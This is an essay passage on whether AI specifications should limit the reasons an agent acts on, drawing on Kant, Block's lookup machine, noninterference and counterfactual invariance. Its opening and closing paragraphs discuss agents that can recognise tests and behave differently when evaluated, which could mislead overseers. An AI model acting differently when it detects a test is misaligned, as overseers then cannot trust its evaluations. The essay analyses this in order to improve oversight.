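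Developers can make tests more realistic, examine records of ordinary use, or alter the agent's internal representation of whether it is being tested and see if its behavior changes. Each method helps, but records show a failure only after it has happened, and altering an internal representation is informative only if researchers have found the right one.

The shortcut studies identify a mechanism that could mislead people about a capable agent. We can't estimate from them how often this will happen, because their subjects lacked the abilities that could make the problem better or worse. That would require experiments on capable agents.

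### When behavior is the same on every input

The strongest claim is that reasons matter even when two systems would do the same thing in every possible situation. Philosophers usually illustrate this with two examples.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper's conduct conforms to duty but isn't done from duty, so it has no moral worth.

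Many people would prefer a shopkeeper who cares about honesty to one who is self-interested, mostly because knowing his motive helps them predict what he will do in situations they haven't seen. The self-interested shopkeeper may overcharge a tourist who comes into an empty shop and will never return. To isolate Kant's point, we have to suppose that cheating would never be profitable, so that both shopkeepers charge fair prices in every possible situation. Customers then have nothing to fear from either, and the two men differ only in what they deserve moral credit for.

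The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations for a fixed time, such as an hour. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything a person could type at each point, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but Block argued that it has no intelligence and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

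Nobody could build the machine, because if a person could type any of 1,000 things at each of 30 turns, it would have to store 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block needs the machine only to be possible in principle, because his argument is about what the word "intelligent" means. A more practical objection is that the machine cannot reply after an hour, but this again concerns inputs outside the range it was built for.

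No shortcut study is relevant to either example. A rule that gives the right output on every possible input isn't a shortcut, and if two systems respond identically to every input, editing the input can't distinguish them. Both systems depend on the input's features in exactly the same way, so any difference in their reasons must lie in their internal processing.

Geirhos and colleagues mention a lookup table, which would reproduce the labels of a dataset as well as any neural network. They object to it because they want a system that generalizes beyond the dataset. Block's objection would still apply even if the table covered every possible input.

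Even the tools for looking inside a model sometimes depend on behavior. Šekrst and Geld explain that researchers often study a substitute network whose parts are easier to read, and accept it as faithful if its outputs match the original's. This test can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same outputs. Altering an internal state of the original model, as researchers did when they changed "Texas" to "California", gives a partly independent check. Such an experiment could distinguish Block's machine from a system that works out its replies, but whether the difference matters would still be a question about minds or morals.

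### Should a specification limit an agent's reasons?

The strongest case for limiting what an agent's actions can depend on is that a reliable limit applies in every situation the agent meets, including the many that no one can test. Such a limit would be especially valuable for an agent that can recognize a test, since more tests of the usual kind would not help. Sometimes people also want independence for its own sake, as when they require a program to keep a secret or a lender to ignore an applicant's race. Veitch and colleagues point out that their requirement of counterfactual invariance, when applied to a protected attribute such as race, is the same as a standard definition of fairness.

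Looking at an agent's reasons can also reveal faults that test questions might miss. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages with English-speaking users. According to Šekrst and Geld, readable descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it was treating these users as Russian, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

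On the other hand, an agent helps or harms people through what it does. If two pneumonia detectors would give the same output for every possible patient, no patient has a practical reason to prefer one. A list of forbidden reasons can also be as incomplete as a list of tests. Nobody writing either list would have thought to include the blue padding around the aeroplane pictures.

The history of computer security partly supports this side. Rushby notes that most earlier definitions of security described a mechanism, namely rules about which users could access which files. It was easy to build systems that obeyed those rules but were obviously insecure. Noninterference improved on these definitions by specifying what outsiders must not be able to learn, without prescribing a mechanism.

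Strict independence can also forbid useful behavior. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) points out that an ordinary password checker violates noninterference, because its answer reveals whether a guess was right. A checker that revealed nothing about the password would be useless. The paper therefore proposes measuring such effects instead of forbidding them altogether. For a classifier, one could limit the share of pictures on which adding a tag changes the answer.

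Rushby describes another way to relax the requirement, called channel control, which allows influence only along approved routes. In his example, the text of a message may leave an encryption device only after encryption, while the address may bypass encryption so that the network can deliver the message. A contract that requires a pneumonia detector to give two separate numbers, one for the lungs and one for the hospital's rate of disease, would be a similar rule. But checking it requires a detector with separate parts, which a single large network usually doesn't have.

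The most serious objection is that reasons are hard to measure. A researcher can paste a tag onto a photograph, but nobody can observe what the same X-ray would have looked like if another hospital had taken it at the same moment. Veitch and colleagues conclude that ordinary data can't directly confirm counterfactual invariance. Researchers can instead check a statistical consequence of it. For example, when the disease causes the X-ray's appearance, an invariant model's output should be independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis.

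A model can pass a check for statistical independence and still depend heavily on the forbidden feature. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proves that such independence places no limit on how far a model is from invariance. Suppose half the horses in a set of pictures are brown and half are white, and half the pictures of each color carry a tag. A classifier answers "horse" for brown horses with a tag and white horses without one, and "car" for the rest. It answers "horse" for half of the tagged pictures and half of the untagged ones, so its answer is statistically independent of the tag. But adding or removing the tag changes its answer for every picture.

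Internal measurements can also miss information. According to Šekrst and Geld, the readable descriptions of Claude's internal states came from a single layer of each model, and a second network could recover only about 60% to 80% of the variation in those states from them. Measuring the overlap between internal directions also largely missed one shortcut, the speaker's name.

The case for limiting the reasons an agent may act on is therefore strongest where someone can name a feature that should never matter and can produce the same input with and without it. A copyright tag meets both conditions, but an agent's awareness of being tested meets only the first, because nobody can yet be sure that they have removed every sign of a test.
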